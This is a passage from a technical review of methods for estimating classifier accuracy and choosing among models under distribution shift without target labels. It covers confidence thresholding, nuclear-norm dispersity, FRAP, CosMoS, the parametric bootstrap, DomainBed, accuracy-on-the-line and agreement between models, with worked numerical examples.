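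Garg and colleagues analyse a toy model in which this holds. The classifier uses one reliable feature and one shortcut, and the shift changes how often the shortcut points to the wrong class. For example, a classifier might tell cows from camels by adding up evidence from the animal's shape, which always points to the right animal, and from the background. When the background fits the animal, the two kinds of evidence add up, so the answer is confident and correct. When the background is misleading, they partly cancel, and the answer is wrong if the background evidence is stronger.

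Suppose that 20% of source images have a misleading background, and that the classifier gets 60% of those wrong and all the other images right. The source error rate is then 12%. Suppose also that the 12% of source images with the lowest confidence, which fall below the threshold, all have misleading backgrounds. If 50% of target images have misleading backgrounds but are otherwise like the source ones, 30% of target answers are wrong and 30% fall below the threshold, so the accuracy estimate of 70% is exact.

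The balance no longer holds if the target images are also hazy, which makes the animal's shape harder to see. The shape then provides less evidence against a misleading background, so the classifier makes more errors and is more confident in them. A smaller share of the errors falls below the threshold, so the estimate can rise while the accuracy falls.

A similar problem arises when a classifier makes almost no errors on the source validation set. The threshold is then close to the lowest source confidence, so the estimate stays near 100% unless target confidences fall below nearly all source confidences.

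### How a confidently wrong candidate wins

To select a model, one can compute the estimate for each candidate, using a separate threshold for each, and choose the candidate with the highest estimate. Suppose B's confidence is below its threshold on 24% of target examples. Suppose also that a third candidate, C, has the same source accuracy as A but relies on a marking that source hospitals put on scans of sick patients, and that the target hospital uses this marking for something else.

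| | Source accuracy | Target examples below threshold | Estimated target accuracy | True target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 30% | 70% | 67% |
| Model B | 87% | 24% | 76% | 78% |
| Model C | 88% | 15% | 85% | 55% |

Between A and B, the method picks the right model. With C added, it picks C, for a selection regret of 23 points. If 35% of C's target answers are confident and wrong and 5% are unconfident and correct, the formula above gives the 30-point overestimate. Average confidence has the same weakness, since high confidence in wrong answers raises a candidate's average. By the impossibility argument, we cannot tell from the outputs alone that C's confident answers are wrong.

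If a network is always overconfident in the same way, its confidence can still track its accuracy closely from one dataset to the next, so the bias does little harm when estimating accuracy. But a ranking compares networks that may be overconfident in different ways, and choosing the highest estimate favours those whose accuracy the method overstates most.

The gap Deng and colleagues found between the two tasks also appeared with methods other than thresholding. Average confidence and the difference of confidences ranked models poorly on the noised CIFAR-10 photographs and the tumour slides, with rank correlations between 0.05 and 0.23.

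### Adding the spread of predictions over classes

A shift can make a classifier put most inputs into a few classes. For example, a network trained on ten kinds of object might label nearly every noisy image a frog. It may do so with high confidence, so average confidence doesn't reveal the problem, but the lack of variety in its predictions does. Deng and colleagues call the variety of predictions "dispersity". They tested measures of confidence alone, dispersity alone and both combined.

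The combined measure that did best overall was the nuclear norm. Put the classifier's probabilities for n target inputs and k classes into a matrix P with one row per input and one column per class. The nuclear norm ‖P‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which describe how much its rows vary in independent directions. Deng and colleagues scale it as

score = ‖P‖_* / √(min(n, k) × n).

Suppose there are two classes and many inputs. If the classifier is certain of every answer and splits the inputs equally between the classes, the score is 1. If it is certain but puts every input in the same class, the score is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If it gives every input a probability of 0.5 for each class, the score is 0.5. Average confidence is 1 in the first two cases.

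To estimate accuracy from the nuclear norm, a user must fit a line on datasets with known accuracy, such as altered copies of the source data. Deng and colleagues therefore measured how well a straight line relates each score to the accuracy of one network across many datasets. Averaged over four setups, R² was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.89 for thresholding, 0.87 for the difference of confidences and 0.86 for average confidence. R² varied more from network to network for the confidence measures. With thresholding, for example, it was 0.98 for one ImageNet network on corrupted images and 0.41 for another. With the nuclear norm, it was at least 0.96 for every network in the four setups.

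The results for ranking many models on one dataset were as follows, as rank correlations with true accuracy.

| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholding | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet variants, average of six | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 variants, average of four | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Real-world shifts, average of three | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
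| Noised CIFAR-10 images only | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Tumour slides only | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

On the ImageNet variants, the nuclear norm was no better than thresholding or the difference of confidences. It helped most where confidence had failed. On the noised images, a measure based only on the mix of predicted classes reached 0.96. This suggests that the less accurate networks were confidently putting too many images into too few classes.

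Choosing a good model depends mostly on the top of the ranking. Deng and colleagues also computed a rank correlation that gives more weight to the best models. On the real-world shifts, it was 0.75 for the nuclear norm and 0.39 for thresholding. They did not report selection regret, so these figures do not show how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing the top-ranked model.

Measures of dispersity work best when the target classes are about equally common. Suppose 10% of a hospital's scans show tumours. A perfect classifier that is certain of every answer scores 0.89 on the nuclear norm. A classifier that confidently calls half of the scans tumours scores 1, even though at most 60% of its answers can be right. Deng and colleagues tested this by making some ImageNet classes rarer than others. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many examples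 as the most common one. Average confidence and the difference of confidences remained reliable.

Deng and colleagues suggest that future work could compare the predictions with the target class frequencies, when the user knows them, instead of with an even split. They also note that their methods need the full set of class probabilities, which some commercial systems do not release, and do not apply directly to outputs outside a fixed list of classes. A language model gives probabilities for the next token, not for whole answers on a fixed list.

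### Checking against a foundation model

All of these measures use the candidate's own outputs, so they can miss errors that the candidate makes with confidence. Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), a method by Li and colleagues, also uses predictions from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can perform many tasks without further training. They use CLIP and SigLIP, which score how similar an image is to each of several short texts, such as class names.

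The foundation model's raw scores are too similar across classes to serve as probabilities, so FRAP first divides them by a temperature and converts the results to probabilities. It chooses the temperature that minimizes the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between these probabilities and the candidate's over the unlabelled target inputs. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical.

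FRAP then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. If c_b is the candidate's confidence on an input and c_r is the foundation model's, the candidate's weight is c_b / (c_b + c_r). The input's score is the sum over classes of the candidate's probability times the averaged probability. As in thresholding, FRAP then finds the cutoff for which the share of source validation examples scoring below it equals the source error rate, and estimates the target error as the share of target examples scoring below the same cutoff.

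Suppose a candidate gives a scan a 90% probability of showing a tumour. If the foundation model gives 70%, the candidate's weight is 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, the averaged probability of a tumour is 0.81, and the score is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.75. If the foundation model gives 30% instead, its confidence is still 70%, because it gives that probability to "healthy". The weights stay the same, but the averaged probability of a tumour falls to 0.64 and the score to 0.61. With a threshold between 0.61 and 0.75, the candidate's prediction would count as an error only in the second case.

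Li and colleagues compared FRAP with nine other methods. The one that performed closest to FRAP was a thresholded version of confidence optimal transport, which measures how far a classifier's predicted probabilities are from a reference mix of classes. These are average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, with CLIP as the foundation model.

| Target data | Average confidence | Thresholding | Thresholded optimal transport | FRAP |
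|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 groups of test sets | 12.3 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Four groups with familiar subtypes of each class | 10.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Four groups with new subtypes of each class | 20.2 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 2.0 | 10.3 | 13.8 | 12.4 |

FRAP's overall lead over optimal transport was only 0.2 points, and each method was best on six of the 18 groups. FRAP did better than plain thresholding on new subtypes, such as dog breeds missing from the source, and worse on familiar ones. This is likely because CLIP's own training data included many of the new subtypes. On handwritten digits, average confidence was far better than all three thresholding methods.

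The foundation model is not accurate enough to replace the missing labels. Treating CLIP's answers as correct gave an average error of 10.3 points, worse than ordinary thresholding. When Li and colleagues replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, FRAP's error was 8.1 points, about 1.6 points higher than with CLIP. Temperature also affects the error. With SigLIP, a fixed temperature gave an error of 5.7 points, while the temperature FRAP learned from the target inputs gave 7.3.

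These results are for estimation only. A shared foundation model could help with ranking because it provides the same reference for every candidate. It could also lead to candidates being ranked too high if they make the same mistakes as the foundation model.

### Choosing a different model for each input

If candidates have different strengths, different models can handle different inputs. In the two-model example, using A on easy items and B on hard ones gives a target accuracy of 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 75 = 79%, one point above B alone. Source accuracy is 91%, three points above A alone.

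In *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed CosMoS, which uses confidence to choose among candidate models. CosMoS first applies temperature scaling to each candidate on source data. To make the candidates similarly calibrated, it then adjusts them to match the one with the largest remaining calibration error. Finally, it divides the target inputs into clusters of about 50 similar examples and, for each cluster, uses the candidate with the highest average confidence. Averaging reduces the noise in individual confidence scores.

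The tests of CosMoS used four datasets in which a shortcut usually, but not always, gives the right answer. In the Waterbirds images, for example, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A network trained in the standard way was more accurate on these common combinations, but one trained to rely less on the background was about 11 points more accurate on the rare ones.

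Chen, Lee and colleagues computed regret for each combination of bird and background, relative to the best candidate for that combination. The average regret was 0.7 points for CosMoS, 2.5 for the best single candidate and 2.8 for an ensemble that averaged the candidates' outputs. CosMoS also had the lowest regret on the two other image datasets. Without clustering, its regret on Waterbirds was 2.8 points, the same as the ensemble's, so most of the benefit came from choosing for groups of similar inputs.

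On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, clustering did not help. The average regret was 0.6 points with clusters, 0.3 without them and 0.2 for the ensemble. Chen, Lee and colleagues explain that the clusters did not group sentence pairs from the same subpopulation.

CosMoS can also select one model for the whole target by taking the one it chooses for the most inputs. In a test with six networks trained on Waterbirds under different settings, the selected network had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy on each subpopulation. This is direct evidence that confidence can guide selection, but it comes from six similar networks on one dataset.

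CosMoS assumes that the target contains the same subpopulations as the source in different proportions, although Chen, Lee and colleagues say it can also be applied to new subpopulations. Clustering removes random noise in confidence but does not correct a candidate that is overconfident on a whole subpopulation. If A were more confident than B on hard items, CosMoS would use A for them, and target accuracy would be 67% instead of 79%.

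## Simulating new labels with the parametric bootstrap, 2022

A fitted model can also simulate the missing labels. If it gives a scan a 90% chance of showing a tumour, one can draw the label "tumour" with probability 0.9 and "healthy" with probability 0.1. After doing this for every target scan, one can measure a candidate's error as if the labels were real. Statisticians call this the parametric bootstrap, and Xu and Tibshirani used it to estimate prediction error under covariate shift. "Bootstrap" more often means resampling the test items, which does not address shift.

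### Resampling test items measures sampling error

The ordinary bootstrap draws from the available test examples with replacement, so some examples appear several times in the new sample and others not at all. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating language models, describes the simplest version. One draws 1,000 new samples, computes the score on each, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as a 95% confidence interval.

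*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applied the bootstrap to cybersecurity tests for language models. The intervals ranged from about ±0.4 to ±7.5 points, depending on the test. On one test, three models scored 89.7, 89.1 and 87.7, and all three intervals overlapped.

Such an interval shows how much the score might change with other questions from the same distribution. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) likewise describes its own bootstrap as a measure of sampling variability given the data used. In the two-model example, model A's source accuracy of 88% on 1,000 items has a 95% interval of about 86% to 90%, and its target accuracy of 67% is far outside that interval.

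Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, split the error of a sample average into two parts:

sample average − target average = (sample average − source average) + (source average − target average).

The usual interval covers only the first part. For model A, the second part is 21 points. Jeong and Rothenhäusler widen the interval to cover both. They estimate the size of the second part from how much several reasonable analyses of the same data disagree. Their theory treats the shift as many small random changes that together are about as large as the sampling error, so it suits minor faults in data collection better than a rise from 20% to 80% hard items.

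With labels from both distributions, resampling can also measure the uncertainty in an estimated effect of a shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) took a model trained on West Virginia data and evaluated it on Maryland data. The paper estimated the effect of the changed relation between inputs and labels at 6.29%, with a standard error of about 1%. Resampling the West Virginia data alone could not reveal this effect.

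### From training error to simulated labels

The parametric bootstrap for prediction error came from work on a different problem. A model's error on its training data usually underestimates its error on new data because, as Efron explained in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (1986), the same data are used to fit the model and to check it. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, had already proposed bootstrap alternatives to cross-validation. One of them, the .632 rule, refits the model on resampled training sets and measures its error on the examples missing from each. It then adds 0.632 times this error to 0.368 times the training error. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) reported that such methods made error estimates less variable, improving efficiency about as much as a 60% larger training set would.

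Another approach adds a penalty to the training error. For squared error,

expected in-sample error = expected training error + (2/n) Σ Cov(y_i, ŷ_i),

where ŷ_i is the prediction for example i, and the in-sample error is the error on fresh labels for the same training inputs. The covariance measures how strongly each label pulls its own prediction towards itself. For least-squares regression with p features and noise variance σ², the penalty is 2pσ²/n, a result known as Mallows' C_p.

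Most other models have no such simple formula. *Unbiased Risk Estimation in the Normal Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap Techniques* (2021) traces the use of the parametric bootstrap here to Breiman in 1992, Ye in 1998 and Efron in 2004. This method draws many sets of new labels from a fitted model, refits on each set and records how closely the predictions follow the labels.

*Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (Efron, 2021) compared this method with cross-validation on simulated outcomes for 200 transplant patients. The bootstrap penalty's root-mean-square error was 71% of cross-validation's. But the conditions were ideal for the bootstrap, because the model used to draw its labels had the same form as the one that generated the data. Efron warns that the estimate is too low when the forms differ, and says cross-validation is popular because it doesn't need them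 to match.

These methods estimate the error at the training inputs. Handling a shift also requires simulated labels at other inputs. *Spatial prediction variance estimation based on covariance penalty* (2014) did this for geographical data by simulating observations at both the measured locations and the locations where values were to be predicted.

### Which error the method estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish three kinds of prediction error. The first is the error of the model fitted to the actual training inputs and labels. The second averages this error over the labels that those training inputs could have had. The third also averages over the training inputs.

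A user about to deploy a model wants to know the error of the model they fitted. Bates and colleagues proved that, for least squares with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is independent of this error once the training inputs are fixed. The estimate therefore gives no information about whether the training labels happened to produce a good or a bad fit. In Efron's transplant simulations, the estimate even tended to be lower when the true error was higher.

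Xu and Tibshirani therefore estimate the second kind of error, but at the target inputs. This is the average loss at those inputs when both the training labels and the target labels are fresh draws from P(y | x).

The method evaluates a way of training a model, so in model selection it can compare sets of features or strengths of regularisation. But it would give nearly the same estimate for two networks that differ only in their random seed, even if one is much worse on the target. A hospital that receives finished models without their training data cannot use the method, because it cannot refit them.

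### Drawing labels, refitting and measuring

The direct version of the method has five steps:

1. Fit the model to the labelled source data.
2. Use the fitted model to draw new labels for the training inputs and for the target inputs.
3. Refit the model on the training inputs with their new labels.
4. Measure the refitted model's average loss on the target inputs, using their new labels as the truth.
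5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the losses.

For a linear regression, drawing a label means computing the fitted value and adding random noise with the estimated variance. For a classifier, it means drawing a class according to the predicted probabilities.

Step 3 accounts for uncertainty in the original fit. Without this step, a classifier's expected accuracy on labels drawn from its own probabilities would be its average confidence on the target. Refitting cannot raise that expected accuracy, because the original classifier already picks the most probable class for every input. The direct estimate of accuracy is therefore at most the average confidence, apart from simulation noise.

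The second version uses the real training labels for part of the estimate:

estimated target error = estimated in-sample error + average simulated difference.

The in-sample error comes from a formula such as Mallows' C_p, or from the bootstrap penalty described above. The difference is the refitted model's simulated error on the target inputs minus its simulated error on the training inputs. The printed algorithm computes both errors with the original fit, but the proof uses the refitted model. With the original fit, the expected difference for least squares would be zero, so the estimate would not account for the shift.

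### The least-squares case

For least squares, a formula gives the same answer without simulation. If the model is correct and the target inputs have mean zero, the expected squared error is

σ² + (σ²/n) × tr(Σ̂⁻¹ Σ),

where Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, Σ is that of the target inputs, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is noise that no model can predict. The second comes from errors in the fitted coefficients, which matter more for inputs far from zero.

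Suppose the noise variance is 25 and there are 100 training examples with 10 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. If the target inputs have the same covariance, the trace is 10 and the expected error is 25 + 0.25 × 10 = 27.5. If each feature has variance 4 in the target data, the trace is 40 and the expected error is 25 + 0.25 × 40 = 35. Cross-validation does not use the target inputs, so it estimates an error of about 28 in both cases.

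The second version of the method gets 35 from a different calculation. It adds the C_p penalty of 5 to the expected training error of 22.5, which gives 27.5, and then adds the simulated difference of 7.5.

### Results on simulated data

Xu and Tibshirani compared both versions to cross-validation on simulated data with a covariate shift. The least-squares test used 100 training examples and 1,000 target inputs. Each had 10 features, whose averages were 0 in the source and 2 in the target. They also tested the lasso, which shrinks the coefficients of a regression and sets some to zero. The table gives the size of the average bias and the average absolute error, both as fractions of the mean true error.

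| Model | Bias: cross-validation | Bias: direct | Bias: with difference | Absolute error: cross-validation | Absolute error: with difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 10 features | 0.766 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.766 | 0.465 |
| Linear lasso, 10 features | 0.452 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0.457 | 0.391 |
| Linear lasso, 50 features | 0.481 | 0.124 | 0.057 | 0.481 | 0.328 |
| Logistic lasso, 10 features | 0.453 | 0.232 | 0.109 | 0.453 | 0.329 |
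| Logistic lasso, 50 features | 0.541 | 0.367 | 0.225 | 0.549 | 0.480 |

The bootstrap removed most of the bias for the linear models and less of it for the logistic ones. It reduced the absolute error much less than the bias. For least squares, a single estimate was off by 47% of the mean true error on average, even though the bias was under 7%. One likely reason is that the method estimates an average over possible training labels, while the true error in each run depends on the labels drawn.

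The lasso results include a correction for shrinkage. The lasso shrinks the coefficients, so labels drawn from the first fit depend too weakly on the features, and refitting to those labels shrinks the coefficients again. One correction multiplies the error estimate by the squared size of the original coefficients divided by the average squared size of the refitted ones. If refitting reduces the squared size by 20% on average, this factor is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Another correction draws the labels from a relaxed lasso, which shrinks the coefficients less. Other regularised models may need their own corrections.

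### Crime rates and images

Xu and Tibshirani's real-data test used 1,887 entries on violent crime rates in US states from 1977 to 2014, with 42 demographic variables as features. They split the data in three ways. For each split, they fitted a lasso to one part and estimated its error on the other. These are the mean squared differences between the estimated and true errors, using the multiplicative correction.

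| Split | Cross-validation | Direct | With difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random entries | 0.0059 | 0.0064 | 0.0059 |
| Random states | 0.572 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Two clusters of dissimilar states | 0.904 | 0.561 | 0.561 |

Without a shift, the bootstrap had no advantage. With dissimilar states, it reduced the mean squared difference by 38%, to 0.561, which is still almost a hundred times the value for random entries. Xu and Tibshirani suggest that the relation between demographics and crime also differs between states, which would violate the covariate-shift assumption. In another test, they trained on six western and southwestern states and estimated the error for each of the other states. The bootstrap estimate was closer to the true error than the cross-validation estimate for every one of them.

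Xu and Tibshirani also tested an image network on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. In one version, the corrupted photographs kept their original labels. In the other, they drew new labels for both the clean and the corrupted photographs from class probabilities predicted by a first network. This guaranteed that P(y | x) was the same in source and target. They then trained a second network on the relabelled clean photographs and estimated its error on the corrupted ones.

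In both versions, the bootstrap estimates correlated with the true error about as well as average confidence and the projection norm, another label-free score, did. The second version favours the bootstrap because the network that supplied the labels had the same architecture as the network being tested. Neither version tests model selection, because the correlations are between estimates and errors for one network across different corruptions. The regression experiments didn't test it either, since they measured how accurate the estimates were but not whether the candidate with the lowest estimate was the best.

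### When the model that draws the labels is wrong

The simulated labels follow the fitted model even where that model is wrong. Suppose the true relation is y = x² plus noise with a variance of 0.01, and that 100 source inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line over this range is y = x − 1/6, which stays within 1/6 of x². At x = 3, the line gives 2.83 and the true value is 9, so the squared error is about 38. A bootstrap from the line draws labels around 2.83, so it estimates a squared error of about 0.03.

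Xu and Tibshirani saw a similar failure in a logistic simulation when they made about a fifth of the features affect the label through their squares. When they combined this change with a covariate shift, none of the estimates was close to the true error. They call this test artificial and drastic, and include it as a warning.

This problem can make model selection favour the wrong candidate. If each candidate draws its own labels, each is tested on simulated data for which its form is correct. Model C from the previous section, which relies on a hospital marking, would draw labels that agree with the marking, so its refitted copies would do well on them.

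Efron notes that the labels can come from a larger model than the one being tested. To choose between models, one could draw one set of labels from a flexible model and test every candidate on it. In the example above, a fitted quadratic would predict about 9 at x = 3, with a standard error of about 0.8, so the straight line's large error would be visible.

But a flexible model's predictions can be very uncertain outside the range of the data. Efron fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to 20 points whose noise had a standard deviation of about 1.4. At x = 11, outside that range, the fitted value had a standard deviation of 12.2.

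Refitting also takes a lot of computation. Efron used 400 draws per candidate in the transplant simulations, and at that rate comparing six candidates takes 2,400 extra fits. This is easy for a small regression but not for a large network. In the image test, Xu and Tibshirani started each refit from an already trained network and limited it to 500 more training steps.

### Extrapolation instead of overlap

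Both weighting and the parametric bootstrap assume that P(y | x) stays the same. Weighting uses real source labels, and Sugiyama and colleagues do not assume that the candidate model has the correct form. But weighting needs source examples that resemble the target inputs. The bootstrap can simulate a label for any input, including images from a scanner that no source hospital has, but nothing in the source data confirms that those labels are realistic.

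In the least-squares example, each feature's variance is four times as large in the target as in the source. If the features are normally distributed, the importance weights have infinite variance, while the bootstrap still gives an expected error of 35. About 13% of each feature's target values lie more than three units from zero, compared with 0.3% of its source values. The estimate of 35 is correct only if the relation stays linear in that range, and there is almost no source data there to test this.

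## Source accuracy and agreement between models, 2020–2024

The simplest selection rule is to ignore the shift and choose the candidate with the highest source accuracy. In the two-model example, the model this rule picks scores 11 points lower on the target data than the other model. Since 2020, researchers have measured how well the rule works on real datasets, and the results range from almost perfect to worse than choosing at random. They have also found that agreement between models, which can be measured without labels, often indicates whether source accuracy is a reliable guide.

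### Three selection rules in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied a harder version of the problem, in which even unlabelled target inputs are missing. The training data come from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and the model must work on a new one. Their software, DomainBed, contained seven image datasets and nine training algorithms. For each algorithm and target domain, they tried 20 random settings and selected among them by three rules:

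- Training-domain validation pools held-out examples from all the source domains and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation leaves out each source domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains, and retrains with those settings on all the source domains.
- The oracle rule picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled target data. A user without target labels can't apply it, but it shows what better selection could achieve.

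Repeating the whole study three times meant training 45,900 networks. The table gives target accuracy in per cent for two of the algorithms. Standard training minimises the average loss over all source examples. Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every source domain.

| Algorithm and data | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
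|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, average of seven datasets | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Invariant risk minimization, average of seven datasets | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Standard training, Colored MNIST only | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Invariant risk minimization, Colored MNIST only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

With standard training, source validation came within two points of the oracle on average across seven datasets. This is a rough measure of regret, because the oracle could not choose among checkpoints and may have missed the best model. Most of the gap came from Colored MNIST (6.5 points) and the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita (5.5 points). On each of the other five datasets, the oracle gained at most 1.4 points.

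Colored MNIST contains coloured handwritten digits in two classes, and the relation between colour and class changes across domains. Leave-one-domain-out selection did worse than guessing on this dataset. Without it, standard training would average 69.5, 68.7 and 70.7 under the three selection rules, so the rules would perform almost equally well.

The selection rule also affected which algorithm looked better. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization beat standard training by 11.7 points under the oracle rule but trailed it by 0.2 points under source validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore call an algorithm incomplete if it has no method for choosing its settings. On average across the seven datasets, no algorithm beat standard training by more than one point under any of the three rules.

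### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for thousands of models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to modern image networks. On many shifts the points fell close to a straight line. Target accuracy was usually lower than source accuracy, but models that did better on the source also did better on the target.

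The lines are straightest after a probit transform of both accuracies. The probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% about 1, and 95% 1.645. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where raw accuracies can differ only slightly.

On this scale, R² was 0.997 for CIFAR-10 models tested on a re-collected version of the dataset, 0.996 for ImageNet models tested on re-collected photographs, and 0.984 for models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

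Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such a line appears. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs of class y are normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the source accuracy

Acc_s = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

In the target, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

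Φ⁻¹(Acc_t) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(Acc_s) + (β/(γσ)) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖.

With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero. Every linear classifier therefore lies near the same line, with slope α/γ. Most lines fitted to real data do not pass through the origin as this one does, so the model explains only part of the pattern.

The derivation also suggests two cases in which a line should not appear. The first is when the direction of the shift is related to the models, which may happen if some of them learned from extra data that resemble the target. The second is when the shape of the noise changes. Miller and colleagues tested the second case by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with noise of equal strength in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

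Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line. ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 without further training formed a different line, with target accuracy closer to source accuracy. If a user's candidates include both kinds of network, the model with higher source accuracy may have lower target accuracy, even though each group closely follows its own line.

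Even when R² is high, source accuracy is also a poor guide to the order of candidates that are nearly tied. Suppose the probits of many models' target accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, and R² is 0.99. The standard deviation around the line is then 0.05, or about 1.4 percentage points for a model with 80% target accuracy. If two candidates differ by half a point on the source, that difference predicts their order on the target little better than chance. The regret from choosing the wrong one is usually small, however, because both are near the line.

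### Where higher source accuracy does not help

Miller and colleagues found no such linear trend between source and target accuracy on Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour slides from several hospitals. Models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs for each kind of model did not remove the variation, and strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, only reduced it.

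Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that higher source accuracy could go with lower target accuracy on the same slides. They took ten networks trained with different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained more classifiers with a penalty that pushes them to rely on different features. Among classifiers built on the same network, target accuracy often rose with source accuracy up to a point and then fell.

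Researchers can miss this pattern because of how they choose models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling trend disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar source accuracy and very different target accuracy, as an earlier large study had reported.

The falling trend was clearest among the classifiers trained with the penalty, which few users would have among their candidates. But Teney and colleagues also tested ordinary training methods on five other datasets and found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four. On Waterbirds and a collection of research papers, the checkpoints with the highest source accuracy did not have the highest target accuracy. Source validation was therefore a poor way to choose between methods or decide when to stop training.

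Teney and colleagues cite Mania and Sra's explanation of the usual lines. It requires that inputs be about as likely in the target as in the source, and that a less accurate model rarely be right where a more accurate one is wrong. The two-model example violates both conditions. Hard items are four times as common in the target, and model B, which is less accurate on the source, correctly answers at least 15% of the hard items that A gets wrong.

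### Disagreement as an estimate of error

A user without target labels cannot draw the accuracy line but can count how often two models give the same answer. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that when they trained two networks of the same design on separate training sets, the networks disagreed on a share of test inputs close to each network's error rate. The match is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of inputs.

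Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds disagreed on about as many test images as each misclassified. In one test with networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, those that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. When the training data differed too, the error was 33.6% and the disagreement 34.8%.

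To select a model this way, one would train a second copy of each candidate and choose the candidate that disagrees least with its copy. Jiang and colleagues compared networks with different widths, depths and other settings on test data with no distribution shift. Disagreement tracked error well overall, with R² generally above 0.85. When networks trained with and without data augmentation were considered separately, R² was around 0.7 in each group and the Kendall rank correlation was around 0.6. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs were in the right order.

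Jiang and colleagues also tested shifts on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error except when the shift was from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, or from sketches to photographs.

### The calibration condition and its critics

Jiang and colleagues prove that expected disagreement equals expected error if the votes of many training runs are calibrated on the target. For example, among all scans for which 80% of runs predict a tumour, two random runs disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If the votes are calibrated, 80% of these scans show tumours. A random run is wrong on 20% of those and on 80% of the healthy ones, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

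Now suppose that after a shift only 60% of these scans show tumours. The votes stay the same, so the disagreement does too, but the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%.

The equality holds if, over all classes together, a class that receives a share q of the votes is correct a share q of the time, even if the classes are not calibrated separately. If this calibration is only approximate, the difference between expected disagreement and expected error is at most the calibration error, summed over classes. The bound is loose. For the CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the difference was 3 points and the bound was almost 10.

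Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof that makes the assumption easier to see. Let v_k(x) be the share of runs that predict class k for input x. Then

expected disagreement = 1 − E[Σ v_k(x)²],
expected error = 1 − E[v_y(x)],

where y is the true label. The first line is the error rate the runs would have if the true labels were random draws from their own votes. Disagreement thus works like the parametric bootstrap, with one run's answer serving as the simulated label for the other.

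Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that the argument is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on the target, the user must know that the votes are calibrated there. Checking this requires target labels, which the user could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in their published version.

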